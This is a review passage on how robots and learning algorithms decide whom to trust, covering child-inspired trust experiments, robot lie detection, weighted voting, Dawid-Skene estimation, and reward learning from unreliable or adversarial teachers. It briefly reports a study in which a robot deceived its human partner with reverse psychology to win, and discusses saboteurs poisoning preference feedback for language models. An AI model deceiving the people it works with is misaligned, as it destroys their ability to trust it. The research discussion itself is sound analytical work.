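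In the second phase, familiarization, two speakers named some of these objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. In the third, explicit judgment, the caregiver asked the robot which speaker was not very good at answering questions. In the last phase, endorsement, the speakers gave conflicting names to a new object and the experimenter asked the robot what it was. The robot had three such trials and scored a point each time it chose the name given by the reliable speaker.

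Patacchiola ran the experiment 25 times with the standard cost table, to represent 4-year-olds, and 25 times with an altered table that treats every speaker as reliable, to represent 3-year-olds. Each run began with different random settings, which he compares to testing different children.

The table compares the robot's scores with those of the children in Koenig and Harris's experiment. An asterisk marks a score reliably better than guessing.

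| | Identified the unreliable speaker (guessing: 0.5) | Adopted the reliable speaker's name, out of 3 (guessing: 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-year-olds | 0.83* | 2.11* |
| Robot, standard table | 0.76* | 2.0* |
| 3-year-olds | 0.74* | 1.19 |
| Robot, altered table | 0.76* | 1.4 |

Each statistical test compares one score with guessing. None compares the robot with the children, or the two versions of the robot with each other. However, Patacchiola's averages and standard deviations imply a difference in endorsement between the two versions that chance would produce only about one time in fifty. The thesis gives the scores for guessing as 1 and 2, which must be a mistake, because the standard robot's 2.0 would then be no better than guessing. The reported test results roughly fit guessing scores of 0.5 and 1.5.

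Statistical significance also means less for a program than for children. Researchers can run a program as often as they like, and with enough runs even a tiny preference would be statistically significant.

The score of 0.76 for identifying the bad speaker is low for such an easy task. To choose, the program randomly labels each speaker "reliable" or "unreliable", with probabilities set by their reputation, and picks a speaker at random when the two labels match. The chance of a right answer is therefore one half plus half the gap between the two reputations. A score of 0.76 implies an average gap of about 0.52, even though one speaker was always right and the other always wrong.

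This gap could arise if the robot's confident beliefs about the familiar objects were right only 76% of the time, because it would mark down the reliable speaker and credit the unreliable one the other 24% of the time. Patacchiola does not report how well the robot had learned the six names, so this is only one possible explanation. But with this method, the robot cannot judge speakers any better than it knows the objects. The children's scores of 0.83 and 0.74 are also well below 1, though the children presumably knew familiar objects such as a ball.

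### Knowing who is wrong without using it

Unlike the sticker network, the word-learning model can represent a child who knows which informant is bad but follows that informant's advice anyway. The robot looks up the speakers' reputations to say who is unreliable, but the cost table determines how much those reputations matter when it learns a word. This suggests that 3-year-olds may keep track of who is wrong but fail to apply that knowledge when they hear a new name.

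However, Patacchiola wrote the altered table to have this effect. It gives equal support to the names the two speakers give, so the robot chooses between them at random, and a score of about 1.5 was predictable without running the experiment. The 1.4 he observed shows that the program works as written.

Patacchiola says that the altered table represents an immature theory of mind. The idea comes from Koenig and Harris, who suggested, according to Pasquini and colleagues, that 3-year-olds choose badly because they have a limited understanding of false belief. A child who can't represent a false belief may not be able to make sense of an adult who calls a ball a shoe, but can understand an adult who says "I don't know."

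The robot's word-learning network, however, contains only the speaker's reputation, the robot's confidence, whether the two agree, and the cost. It doesn't represent what the speaker believes, so a robot can pass the experiment without attributing mental states to anyone. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless includes the experiment in its survey of machines that attribute mental states to others, and notes that the field has no standard set of tests.

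A robot with the altered table ignores speakers' track records when it learns a word, so it would also fail two tests that 3-year-olds pass. Koenig and Harris's test included an ignorant speaker, and Pasquini and colleagues' test included one speaker who was always right and one who was always wrong.

Pasquini and colleagues proposed a test of whether children count a speaker's mistakes or track the proportion of mistakes. Both speakers make four mistakes, but one is right half the time and the other less often. With the standard table, the robot should prefer the speaker who is right half the time, because the model's reputation formula tracks proportions. Patacchiola suggests inconsistent speakers as a good test of the model, because his own were always right or always wrong.

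Patacchiola also concedes that a simpler model might give the same results. A program could keep the same reputations and always adopt the name given by the speaker with the higher reputation. It would need no cost, actor or critic, and it would probably score better than 2.0. He replies that a model should also represent the brain systems behind trust. That is a reasonable aim, but the robot's answers provide no evidence that this model achieves it.

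### The need for a trusted first teacher

The robot should not rate anyone until it is confident about something, but it can become confident about names only by believing what someone tells it. Patacchiola avoids this circularity by having the robot trust the caregiver from the start.

Patacchiola presets the caregiver's reputation, which makes the caregiver's answers the standard by which the robot judges other speakers. Without the preset, the caregiver would start at 0.5 like everyone else. The robot could still learn, but more slowly, because it would treat each suggestion as reliable only half the time. It would also learn just as readily from the speaker who gets everything wrong. If that speaker came first, the robot might learn to call the ball a shoe and then lower the reputation of the next person who called it a ball.

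The caregiver's reputation is unlikely to fall much, because the robot compares the caregiver's statements with beliefs it learned from the caregiver. A caregiver who consistently taught it six wrong names would keep an almost perfect reputation. If the robot had learned those names thoroughly, a speaker who then named all six objects correctly would end up with a reputation of zero.

Children seem to start with a similar assumption. Sobel and Corriveau (2010) cite evidence that 4-year-olds expect adults to be reliable by default. But the robot learned six words from one person, while most children hear the same words from many people who don't all make the same mistakes, so they have a chance to notice when one person's usage is odd.

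This design is closer to Reid's view of testimony than to Hume's, because the robot has no independent reasons to trust the caregiver. It needs such reasons less when it can see results for itself. In the sticker game, for example, it could judge informants without a trusted teacher, and a household robot can check whether the passport was in the desk. A designer therefore needs to ask, for each subject, whether the robot will be able to check what people tell it, and somebody has to choose its first teacher for subjects where it can't.

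The starting reputation setting that leads the robot to trust its caregiver could also do harm, by leading it to distrust someone who has not yet spoken. Patacchiola suggests biasing this setting to model prejudice.

### When a speaker corrects a confident mistake

The robot identifies an unreliable speaker by noticing when they contradict what it confidently believes. If the robot is wrong, it will also lose trust in a person who corrects it. Koenig and Harris's experiment cannot reveal this problem because the children already know the right names for the familiar objects.

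Suppose the father has taught the robot that a blue bottle under the sink contains dish soap, but it contains bleach. His daughter has named three other things while the robot was confident, and it agreed each time, so her reputation is 3/3, or 1. She now says that the bottle contains bleach. The robot confidently rejects this, counts her answer as unreliable and lowers her reputation to 3/4, or 0.75.

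Her correction may still help. The program updates her reputation before it adjusts the robot's belief, so she has a 75% chance of weakening that belief and a 25% chance of strengthening it. If she repeats the correction and the robot stays confident, her reputation falls to 3/5, 3/6 and then 3/7. Her fourth correction is therefore more likely to strengthen the mistaken belief (57%) than to weaken it (43%). The robot keeps only one reputation for each person, so it will also trust her less about everything else. Meanwhile, it will count her father's answer as reliable whenever he repeats his mistake.

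The outcome depends on how quickly the robot's beliefs change. If one or two corrections make it unsure, it will usually stop lowering its trust in the daughter and may come to accept what she says. If its beliefs change slowly, she may lose her good reputation before the robot becomes unsure.

A stranger would fare worse. If a plumber's first remark to the robot is that the bottle contains bleach, the plumber's reputation drops from 0.5 to 0/1, or 0. The cost is then certain to be negative, so a correct warning makes the robot surer of its mistake. With 100 earlier agreements, the plumber's reputation would drop only to 0.99. Corriveau and Harris describe the possibility that familiar people build up a "deep reservoir of trust", which a few mistakes would barely affect. The formula gives such a reservoir only to long-standing acquaintances.

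The plumber's warning backfires because of an odd entry in the cost table. When the robot is confident and the speaker is unreliable, the robot's belief strengthens whether the speaker agrees or disagrees. If the speaker were guessing, neither response should change the belief. If the speaker always lied, disagreement should strengthen it and agreement should weaken it.

A better rule would allow for the robot being wrong. Suppose the robot's belief about the bottle has a 90% chance of being right, and so does anything the daughter says. If they disagree and one of them must be right, either the robot is right and she is wrong (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), or she is right and the robot is wrong (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). The two explanations are equally likely, so the robot should count half a mistake against her and become much less sure about the bottle. Shafto and colleagues' model can divide the error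 between the robot and the informant like this because it infers the truth and the informant's knowledge together. Patacchiola's robot first decides who is right, and it always picks itself when it is confident.

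## Robot tests with changing partners and with people who lie

The informants in the experiments with Pepper and iCub were always right or always wrong. But real people get better or worse at things, and someone who has always told the truth can start lying. Roboticists have tried making robots update their record of each person, which may not reveal a change in time, and making them look for signs of lying while the person is speaking.

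### Building a line of blocks

Vinanzi, Cangelosi and Goerick took the first approach in *The collaborative mind* (2021). In their game, a person and a Sawyer robot face each other across a table with four colored blocks, two on the left and two on the right. The person builds a line by taking blocks alternately from the two sides, which allows eight different lines. A demonstrator shows the robot each line once, and the robot learns to use a partner's posture and gaze to predict which line they plan to build.

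The robot then helps a new partner. It hands over the blocks it expects the partner to need next, unless it distrusts the partner and the partner has broken the rule in the line so far. In that case, the robot places the blocks itself and explains the mistake. A trial succeeds if the finished line is valid.

The robot decides whom to trust with the belief network from the sticker game, but a simpler score that the researchers call "artificial opinion" tracks its decisions:

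opinion = (positive episodes − negative episodes) / (positive episodes + negative episodes)

An episode is positive if the partner builds a valid line and negative if the partner breaks the rule, whether by accident or on purpose. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the robot trusts anyone who scores 0 or more. In most tests it started with four positive episodes, as if it had already seen the partner succeed four times. (The paper gives the starting opinion as 0.4, but by the formula it should be 1.)

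The researchers planned to use the physical robot, but the COVID-19 lockdown kept them out of the laboratory. They simulated the robot and its partners instead, basing the virtual robot on data from an earlier experiment. Each of the seven simulated partners played 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated the tests that involved chance 10 or 20 times.

| Simulated partner | Success without the trust model | Success with it |
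|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0 | 0.97 |
| Succeeds 50 times, then fails 50 times | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fails 50 times, then succeeds 50 times | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Succeeds 50% of the time, in random order | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Succeeds 80% of the time, in random order | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Succeeds 20% of the time, in random order | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Succeeds 80% of the time, but the robot starts out distrustful | 0.80 | 0.81 |

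After a few rounds, the robot lost trust in the partner who always failed and corrected every line from then on. With the partner who succeeded half the time at random, the robot's success rate ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, because a few early failures could make it distrust the partner, while later ones made little difference. It never lost trust in the partner who succeeded 80% of the time, so it let all 20 of that partner's mistakes through.

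Vinanzi and colleagues conclude that estimating trust improves collaboration, with an average gain of 0.33. But their measure, the success rate, favors distrust. The robot knows the rule and can see when a line breaks it, and its corrections seem to have worked every time, so a robot that trusted nobody and checked every line would have done at least as well with all seven partners. Trust is useful when checking is impossible or impractical, or when a competent person would rather work without supervision, and the success rate doesn't measure these benefits. For example, one partner improved halfway through and the robot kept distrusting them until almost the end, yet that test has one of the two highest scores in the table.

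The simulation can show exactly what the trust rule does with a given sequence of successes and failures, but not whether real people produce such sequences or how they react when a robot takes over their work. The scores also leave out the robot's own mistakes. The researchers give a partner who never breaks the rule a success rate of 100%, although their earlier experiment produced a rate of only 80%.

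### A partner who changes

The trust model did not help the robot at all with the partner who succeeded 50 times and then failed 50 times. When the failures began, the robot had 54 positive episodes, including the four it started with. After ten failures its opinion was (54 − 10) / (54 + 10), or 0.69. After 25 it was 0.37, and after all 50 it was still positive, at 0.04. The robot would have become distrustful only after 55 failures.

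This happens because the formula gives every episode the same weight, however old it is. A partner with 1,000 good episodes could fail 1,000 times in a row before losing the robot's trust. If a grandfather gave a household robot good advice for years and then his memory began to fail, the robot would follow his mistaken advice for years more.

The same weighting also makes the robot slow to regain trust in a partner. The partner who failed first had 4 positive and 50 negative episodes at the halfway point, so the robot needed to see 46 successes before its opinion of that partner returned to 0.

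Children can react much faster. In Stengelin and colleagues' experiment, almost all the children mistrusted a partner after being misled once. That would be an overreaction to a single honest mistake, but it limits the damage a previously helpful partner can do after turning against them.

### Forgetting old episodes

The 2019 robot let its memories fade when it formed a first impression of a stranger, but neither robot forgets anything when it judges a partner it already knows. If the block-building robot counted only the last ten episodes, all ten would be successes when the good partner turned bad. After five failures the opinion would be 0, and the robot would still trust the partner. After the sixth it would be (4 − 6) / 10, or −0.2, and the robot would stop trusting the partner. Six failures would go uncorrected instead of 50, and the success rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.94 if the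 robot's corrections always worked.

A robot with a short memory is more likely to mistake bad luck for a real change. If a robot remembers ten episodes and distrusts a partner after six failures, it will wrongly distrust a partner who succeeds 80% of the time only about 0.6% of the time. If it remembered only three episodes, it would notice a change after two failures, but it would also wrongly distrust this partner about 10% of the time.

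Forgetting also makes trust easier to regain. If the robot kept ten episodes in memory, a partner who had failed 50 times in a row would need only five successes to win back its trust. This helps a partner who has since learned the task, but a cheat could take advantage of it.

A designer can gradually reduce the weight of old episodes instead of dropping them at a fixed point. In their review of trust models in robotics, Vinanzi and colleagues describe a 2013 model by Boer and colleagues in which past trust decays over time.

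Another option is for the model to allow for partners changing. Suppose a good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, and there is a 1% chance before each round that the partner switches type. After a long run of successes, Bayes' rule gives a 9% probability that the partner has turned bad after one failure, 50% after two and 90% after three. Another thousand successes beforehand would make almost no difference, because the partner could have switched at any time. The designer still has to guess how often people change, and a wrong guess would make the robot revise its trust too quickly or too slowly.

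None of these methods lets the robot work out why a partner has started to fail. The block-building robot treats a tired partner and a saboteur the same. This works in the game because the robot corrects the line either way, but with the passport, the difference between an honest mistake and a lie would matter.

### Signs of lying in an interview

A robot cannot predict an honest person's first lie from their record. Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues (2019), in *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?*, looked for signs of lying in the conversation itself. They reasoned that inventing a plausible story takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and that this effort tends to widen the pupils and delay the answer.

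The researchers recruited 28 people and analyzed the results of 26. Each person watched two videos of robberies. After one video they answered questions truthfully, and after the other they had to imagine that the robber was a relative and lie to protect him or her. The iCub robot asked half the questions and a human interviewer asked the rest. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers measured their pupil size, their rapid eye movements, how long they took to answer and how long they spoke.

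When people lied, they took longer to answer and their pupils were larger on average. They also spoke more briefly when answering open-ended questions. These differences were similar with the robot and the human interviewer, so people do not seem to lie to a robot in an entirely different way.

Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to label each answer true or false. The table shows results for their best models that used only eye and speech measurements. The first four rows show tests on people who were not in the training data, and the last row shows a test on new answers from people who were.

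| Answers tested | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both interviewers | 69% | 82% | 44% |
| Robot interviewer only | 65% | 88% | 58% |
| Human interviewer only | 69% | 78% | 40% |
| Both interviewers, earlier pilot study | 63% | 68% | 42% |
| Both interviewers, familiar people | 73% | 71% | 24% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so the signals carry some information. But the first row is based on only 200 answers, which came from about five people, since each participant answered 40 questions about the videos. Accuracy dropped to 63% in the pilot study, which used different questions, and that figure may be a better guide to how the program would do elsewhere.

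The researchers analyzed the recordings after the interviews, so iCub did not catch anyone lying during them, despite the title. They marked the beginning and end of each answer by hand because the automatic method had trouble with people who made sounds before answering.

### False accusations

The researchers tuned the program to miss as few lies as possible, arguing that a false alarm can be sorted out afterwards, while a missed lie could have worse consequences. This tuning might suit a police interview in which a detective follows up every alarm. It would be much less suitable for checking whether children have done their homework or patients have taken their medication, which the researchers also suggest as uses for robots.

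In the experiment, half the answers were lies. Suppose that at home only one statement in 20 is a lie, and that the program performs as it does in the first row of the table. Out of 1,000 statements, it would catch 41 of the 50 lies and wrongly flag 418 of the 950 truths, so 9% of the statements it flagged would be lies. If it already had data on the family and performed as it does in the last row, 13% would be lies.

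A flag multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by 0.82/0.44, or about 1.9. The robot could use this as one weak piece of evidence among others, but it shouldn't go to the garage just because it flagged the father's "upstairs". There would still be a 91% chance that he meant what he said.

Pupils also widen for reasons other than lying. *Truth and lies in your eyes*, a study of how people's pupils respond when they lie to White and Black partners, lists changes in light, mental effort, interest, surprise and uncertainty among the things that affect pupil size. A father trying hard to remember where he put the passport could look like a liar. If he is confidently wrong, he should show no sign of lying, because he believes what he says. Even with a perfect lie detector, the robot would know only whether he was sincere. It would still need his track record, or some idea of what he has seen,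 to judge whether he was right.

### A card game with exactly one lie

In *Magic iCub*, Pasquali, Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues (2021) had the robot detect lies on its own during a card game. The player drew six picture cards, memorized one as the secret card and laid all six face down. iCub pointed to each card in turn, and the player picked it up and described it. The player had to describe the secret card falsely and the other five truthfully. The player wore eye-tracking glasses, and iCub chose as the secret card the one for which the player's right pupil was widest, on average, during the description.

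The robot picked the secret card in 30 of 34 games, or 88%. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The researchers recruited 39 people but left out five: two because of technical problems, two because they didn't follow the rules, and one because they took much longer than everyone else. The experimenter also had to stop and restart five games, mostly because of trouble with the glasses.

This result is much better than the one from the interviews, but the task was also much easier. The method assumed that exactly one of the six descriptions was false, so iCub only had to compare the player with themselves over a few minutes. In ordinary conversation, the number of lies isn't known in advance. One of the excluded players misunderstood the rules and lied about all six cards, which the method can't handle.

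The same players then played a second game, in which they could lie about as many of six new cards as they liked. iCub judged 71% of the descriptions correctly, using what it had learned about their pupils in the first game. It caught 57% of the lies and, by inference from the published figures, wrongly flagged about one in six truthful descriptions. It made fewer false accusations than the interview program but missed many more lies.

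The four wrong guesses in the first game show how the method can fail. In one case, the experimenter interrupted the first description by mistake, and iCub picked that card. Pasquali and colleagues suspect that the player's pupils were still wide because the game was new. Another player's pupils were smallest during the lie. A third player said they were used to creative thinking, and the fourth described the card vaguely instead of inventing anything. These last two may have found it easy to lie. Practiced liars may too, so the method could miss the people a robot would most need to catch.

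When the researchers asked how iCub had found the secret card, 27 of the 39 players did not mention their eyes. The game therefore did not test the method against people who knew how it worked and were trying to beat it. *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* notes that people may be able to use countermeasures against tests based on response times, another signal in the interview study.

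People may notice things the robot doesn't. In *Human vs Robot Lie Detector* (Pasquali, Gaggero and colleagues, 2021), observers watched videos of people speaking to iCub and judged who was lying. They did better on the videos iCub had misjudged than on those it had judged correctly. They mentioned a wide range of behavior, while iCub relied only on pupil size. The researchers suggest that people and robots could judge together, which might reduce false accusations if the robot raised an alarm only when a person also had doubts.

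Unlike the block-building study, these experiments used real people, so they can show that pupils and pauses differ between lies and truths under controlled conditions. But the experimenters asked for the lies, and nobody risked a relationship or a job by telling one. People might show stronger signs of lying when more is at stake, but an honest person who fears not being believed may show the same signs. Neither robot used its judgments to decide whose advice to follow, so the experiments also don't show how a robot should treat someone after flagging a lie.

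### Trusting whoever makes the work easier

In *Trust in robot–robot scaffolding* (2023), Kirtay and colleagues propose that a robot should trust partners who reduce the amount of computation it has to do. Pepper performed a visual memory task with help from instructors who followed different strategies, and decided which of them to trust by monitoring its own computational load instead of the instructors. In a second set of experiments, Pepper became the teacher and helped a less capable robot, Nao, with the task. The researchers varied whether Pepper had a theory of mind and a memory of earlier tasks.

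They report that this kind of trust led Pepper to choose its partners effectively and to teach Nao well. An advantage of the method is that the robot can measure its own effort, so it doesn't need anyone to tell it which answers were right. Patacchiola's word-learning robot, by contrast, needed a trusted caregiver to get started.

However, advice can make a task easier without being true. If the father says firmly that the passport is in the desk, the robot can stop considering other places, whether he is right or not. Workload is a good guide to whether advice is true only where bad advice soon makes the task harder, such as by forcing the robot to search the house again, so it is a poor guide when someone tells the robot the name of a new object.

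### Few successors since 2022

Few roboticists have continued to build robots that judge people the way young children do. According to the review by Vinanzi and colleagues, the number of papers a year on trust models for robots rose from 3 in 2013 to 19 in 2023. Of the 101 papers they reviewed, 40 have a robot assess people and 12 have it assess other robots, with two doing both. But 17 of the 40 base the robot's trust on how well the person performs a task, which is closer to the block-building game than to judging testimony. Only two of the five studies in which a humanoid robot did the trusting date from 2022 or later: the study by Kirtay and colleagues and the journal version of Patacchiola's word-learning model.

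Cangelosi, who worked on both the sticker and the word-learning robots, has also studied the opposite question of how a robot can keep a person's trust. In *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023), a robot and a person play a game together against a human opponent. When the robot learned only to maximize the team's performance, it sometimes used reverse psychology, and its partner's trust would collapse when the partner discovered the deception. The researchers therefore gave the robot a theory of mind, a model of what its partner believed, and changed its rewards to discourage such tricks.

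The closest recent work comes from researchers who study teams of people and software agents, not child development. *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, by Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, defines a person's trustworthiness by whether they will do a task and whether they can. This resembles the split between helpfulness and knowledge in Shafto and colleagues' model of children's trust, though it concerns doing a job rather than telling the truth. Centeio Jorge's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, is on the same subject.

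People may also want to know whether a robot trusts them. Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and Jonker (2025) tested what happens when an artificial teammate tells people how trustworthy it judges them to be. Explaining the judgment increased people's trust in the teammate and their satisfaction, but displaying it as a graphic did not. An explanation could also let the person correct the robot. For example, if the robot told the daughter it distrusted her because of what she had said about the bleach, she could show it the label on the bottle.

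## Algorithms that weigh several human teachers

The robot in the sticker game keeps a separate record for each person and cannot combine them when people disagree. Machine learning researchers have worked on this problem for much longer, mainly because they often have several people label the same item and get different answers.

### Weighing votes by accuracy

Suppose a household robot is looking for the car keys, which are equally likely to be in the hall or the kitchen. The mother says they are in the hall, while the uncle and the lodger both say the kitchen. On such questions, the mother is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% each. If all three make their mistakes independently, the probability that the mother is right is:

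(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8

The robot should therefore go to the hall, although most of its advisers say otherwise. If it always followed the majority of the three, it would be right 79% of the time, less often than if it listened only to the mother.

The same calculation works as a vote in which each person's weight depends on their accuracy *p*:

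weight = log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, the mother's weight is 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, or 0.81 together before rounding. The difference of 1.39 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, as before. Six people like the uncle would be needed to outvote the mother. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero, and someone who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so the robot should reverse their advice.

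*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that these weights are optimal when people's errors are independent and their accuracies are known. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies the same weights to the answers of several language models and proves that a plain majority vote is optimal when the models are equally accurate.

A robot can choose wrongly if it treats people who repeat one another as independent sources. If the lodger never looked for the keys and is repeating what the uncle said, the two are one source, and the probability that the mother is right rises to 0.36 / 0.42, or 0.86. A robot that counted them separately would still go to the hall. But if the uncle has told five people, each of whom also has a record of 60%, and all six now say "kitchen", the robot would calculate a probability of only 0.44 for the hall and go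 to the kitchen, although the correct probability is still 0.86.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

The weights require accuracies, and a robot can't measure those if nobody ever tells it the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may be unavailable. A simple version of their procedure has four steps:

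1. Guess the answer to every question by majority vote.
2. Score each person by how often they agree with the guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, using the scores as accuracies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

After the first round, the answers are probabilities, so people get partial credit. Someone whose answer has a probability of 0.7 gets 0.7 of a point.

Suppose the robot has asked the mother, the uncle and the lodger 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and doesn't know how accurate each of them is. With the accuracies above, all three would agree on about 34 questions. The mother would disagree with the other two on about 18, the uncle on about 24, and the lodger on about 24. The procedure starts with only these counts.

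| Round | Mother's estimated accuracy | Uncle's and lodger's, each | Probability that the mother is right when both contradict her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 77% | 67% | 0.45 |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 0.51 |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 0.80 |

At first the robot sides with the majority, as it did when guessing the answers. But the mother agrees with each of the others more often than they agree with each other, which gradually raises the robot's estimate of her accuracy. Dawid and Skene described the method as "slow but sure", and here the robot starts to take her side in the sixth round and needs hundreds more rounds for its estimates to settle.

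Their full model has a table for each person of how likely that person is to give each possible answer, depending on which answer is true, so it can represent somebody who says "kitchen" too often (*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, 2018). The version above, with one accuracy per person, is called the one-coin model.

The procedure fails if the majority makes the same mistakes. Suppose the lodger always copies the uncle. The mother then agrees with the pair on about 58 of the 100 questions. The pair wins every vote, so the uncle and the lodger each score 100% and the mother scores about 58%. Repeating the steps can't correct this, because the pair's perfect scores outweigh her answers. The procedure also fails when most of the teachers agree on false answers in advance, or when they are honest but all learned the same wrong thing.

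Even without copying, the counts can't show whether the teachers are mostly right or mostly wrong, because they would be the same if the mother were right 10% of the time and the others 40%. The procedure yields the higher accuracies only because it initially assumes that the majority is right. To rule out the lower ones, the robot needs at least a few answers it can trust for some other reason, as the word-learning robot needed its caregiver.

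### Learning behavior from several people

People also teach machines by commenting on what they do. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, had a program learn small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger while a simulated teacher called some of its moves "right" or "wrong". They described the teacher by a consistency *C*, the probability that a label is correct. If a move has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good move is:

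C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For a teacher with a consistency of 0.8, this gives an estimate of 0.80 after one "right", 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three. Each label adds the same log-odds weight as in the weighted vote. The program then multiplies this estimate by its own, which it has learned from playing the game.

However, Griffith and colleagues gave the program a value for *C* and left estimating it to future work. When the true value was 0.8 and the program was set to 0.55, it learned little more than it would have without a teacher. A setting of 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but the researchers warn that overestimating a teacher can lead to bad habits, especially if feedback is rare.

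Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, added the missing estimate of each trainer's consistency. Their program learned Pac-Man from eight simulated trainers with consistencies from 0.2 to 0.9, and its estimates for all eight converged on the true values. A trainer at 0.2 helped about as much as one at 0.8. The program could tell them apart because the game also gave it points, so it could check the trainers' feedback independently, like a robot that can look for the sticker itself.

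A person may be good at one thing and bad at another, which a single score can't show. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) present a program that uses people's demonstrations of a task to estimate both the best way to do it and each person's expertise, which can vary with the situation. The program assumes that people with no expertise act at random and experts act well. In one simulation, each of three demonstrators was expert at one task and acted almost at random in the other two. The program combined their strengths and earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three were good at every task, the program earned slightly less than they did (0.89 compared with 0.94).

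Beliaev and colleagues also used data from real people. Given millions of chess games by players in five rating groups, the program ranked the groups correctly without seeing the ratings. It also learned from six human operators to put a nut on a rod with a robot arm. With demonstrations from the two worst operators, it succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 39% for the strongest method that ignored who had given each demonstration. With all six operators, both methods succeeded 78% of the time. Letting expertise vary by situation did not help in the experiments with human data, so the evidence for that feature comes from the simulation. The program also cannot represent a demonstrator who deliberately shows the wrong thing.

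A robot can also choose whom to ask. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) considered a program that recommends research papers to a student and learns which kinds are relevant by asking three professors to compare them. Each question takes up a day, on which the student gets no recommendation. Across 20 simulated tasks, the program scored highest if it could decide both when to ask and which professor to consult.

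A less accurate teacher can be more informative than a perfect one. A perfect judge always prefers the better of two papers, so the choice doesn't show how much better it is. A less accurate judge confuses similar papers more often than very different ones, so the rate of mistakes shows how large the difference is. The principle is sound, but the example exaggerates it. By the published formula, the less accurate professor would pick a paper with a relevance of 8 over one with a relevance of 5 only 50.7% of the time, and the program would need tens of thousands of answers to learn anything useful from that.

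### Malicious and unreliable feedback in recent work

In 2026, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested what happens when some teachers consistently prefer the worse of two options. Their program watches simulated teachers compare pairs of behaviors. From the comparisons, it learns a reward *R* for each behavior and a trust value α for each teacher:

P(teacher prefers A to B) = σ(α × (R(A) − R(B)))

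Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A positive α means the program follows the teacher, a value near zero means it ignores them, and a negative value means it reverses their preferences. The teachers don't have to judge the same pairs, so the program can't just count votes on each comparison.

The program learned the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and one adversary. It failed in all 200 with one reliable teacher and three adversaries, because it trusted the adversaries and reversed the reliable teacher's feedback. Hosseini and colleagues then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, random and adversarial teachers. The program succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered adversaries, did little better than chance when the numbers were equal, and learned the opposite of the right reward when adversaries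 were in the majority.

The cause is the ambiguity in the car keys example. Reversing the reward and every teacher's trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine which version is right. The program has to start with a neutral estimate of the reward and equal trust in every teacher, which makes its first step roughly a majority vote. When it started with a large random estimate of the reward instead, it succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable teachers and one adversary.

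As long as most teachers are honest, reversing a liar's answers works much better than ignoring them. In a simulated sweeping task with one adversary among four teachers, the program succeeded about 85% of the time. A method that filters out suspicious comparisons succeeded about half as often, and one that trusts everyone equally almost never succeeded. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing a random teacher with an adversary raised the average score from 263 to 533, because the program can learn from a consistent liar but not from random answers. With the same comparisons, a version of Dawid and Skene's model leveled off at a score of about 850, while the new program reached 950.

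When one teacher randomly switched between honest and reversed answers, the program learned to ignore that teacher instead of reversing the answers. It has only one trust value per teacher, so it also can't represent someone who is honest about most things and lies about one. All the teachers were simulated, and real saboteurs could choose when to lie.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers people who misreport their preferences to steer the system that learns from them. Such a person could earn a high reliability score by answering honestly wherever the outcome doesn't matter to them.

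Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, and many training methods treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used a procedure like Dawid and Skene's to estimate the reliability of 227 people who had made 10,461 comparisons. They gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agreed.

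The resulting models usually did better, though often only slightly. On one benchmark of difficult requests, the win rate of a model trained with a standard method rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but in another case it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The procedure also classified 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and the researchers removed ties from the training data.

Huang and colleagues found that some people received very low reliability scores, mainly because they had judged few comparisons. A system that dropped everyone with a low score would therefore drop newcomers. A second data set did not identify who had made each judgment, so the researchers used each judgment's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. Training still improved, which is encouraging for the method but shows little about any individual's reliability.

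### Disagreement about values

All these methods assume that there is one right answer and that people differ in how well they know it. That assumption holds for a question like where the car keys are, but not for many of the things people ask a robot to do.

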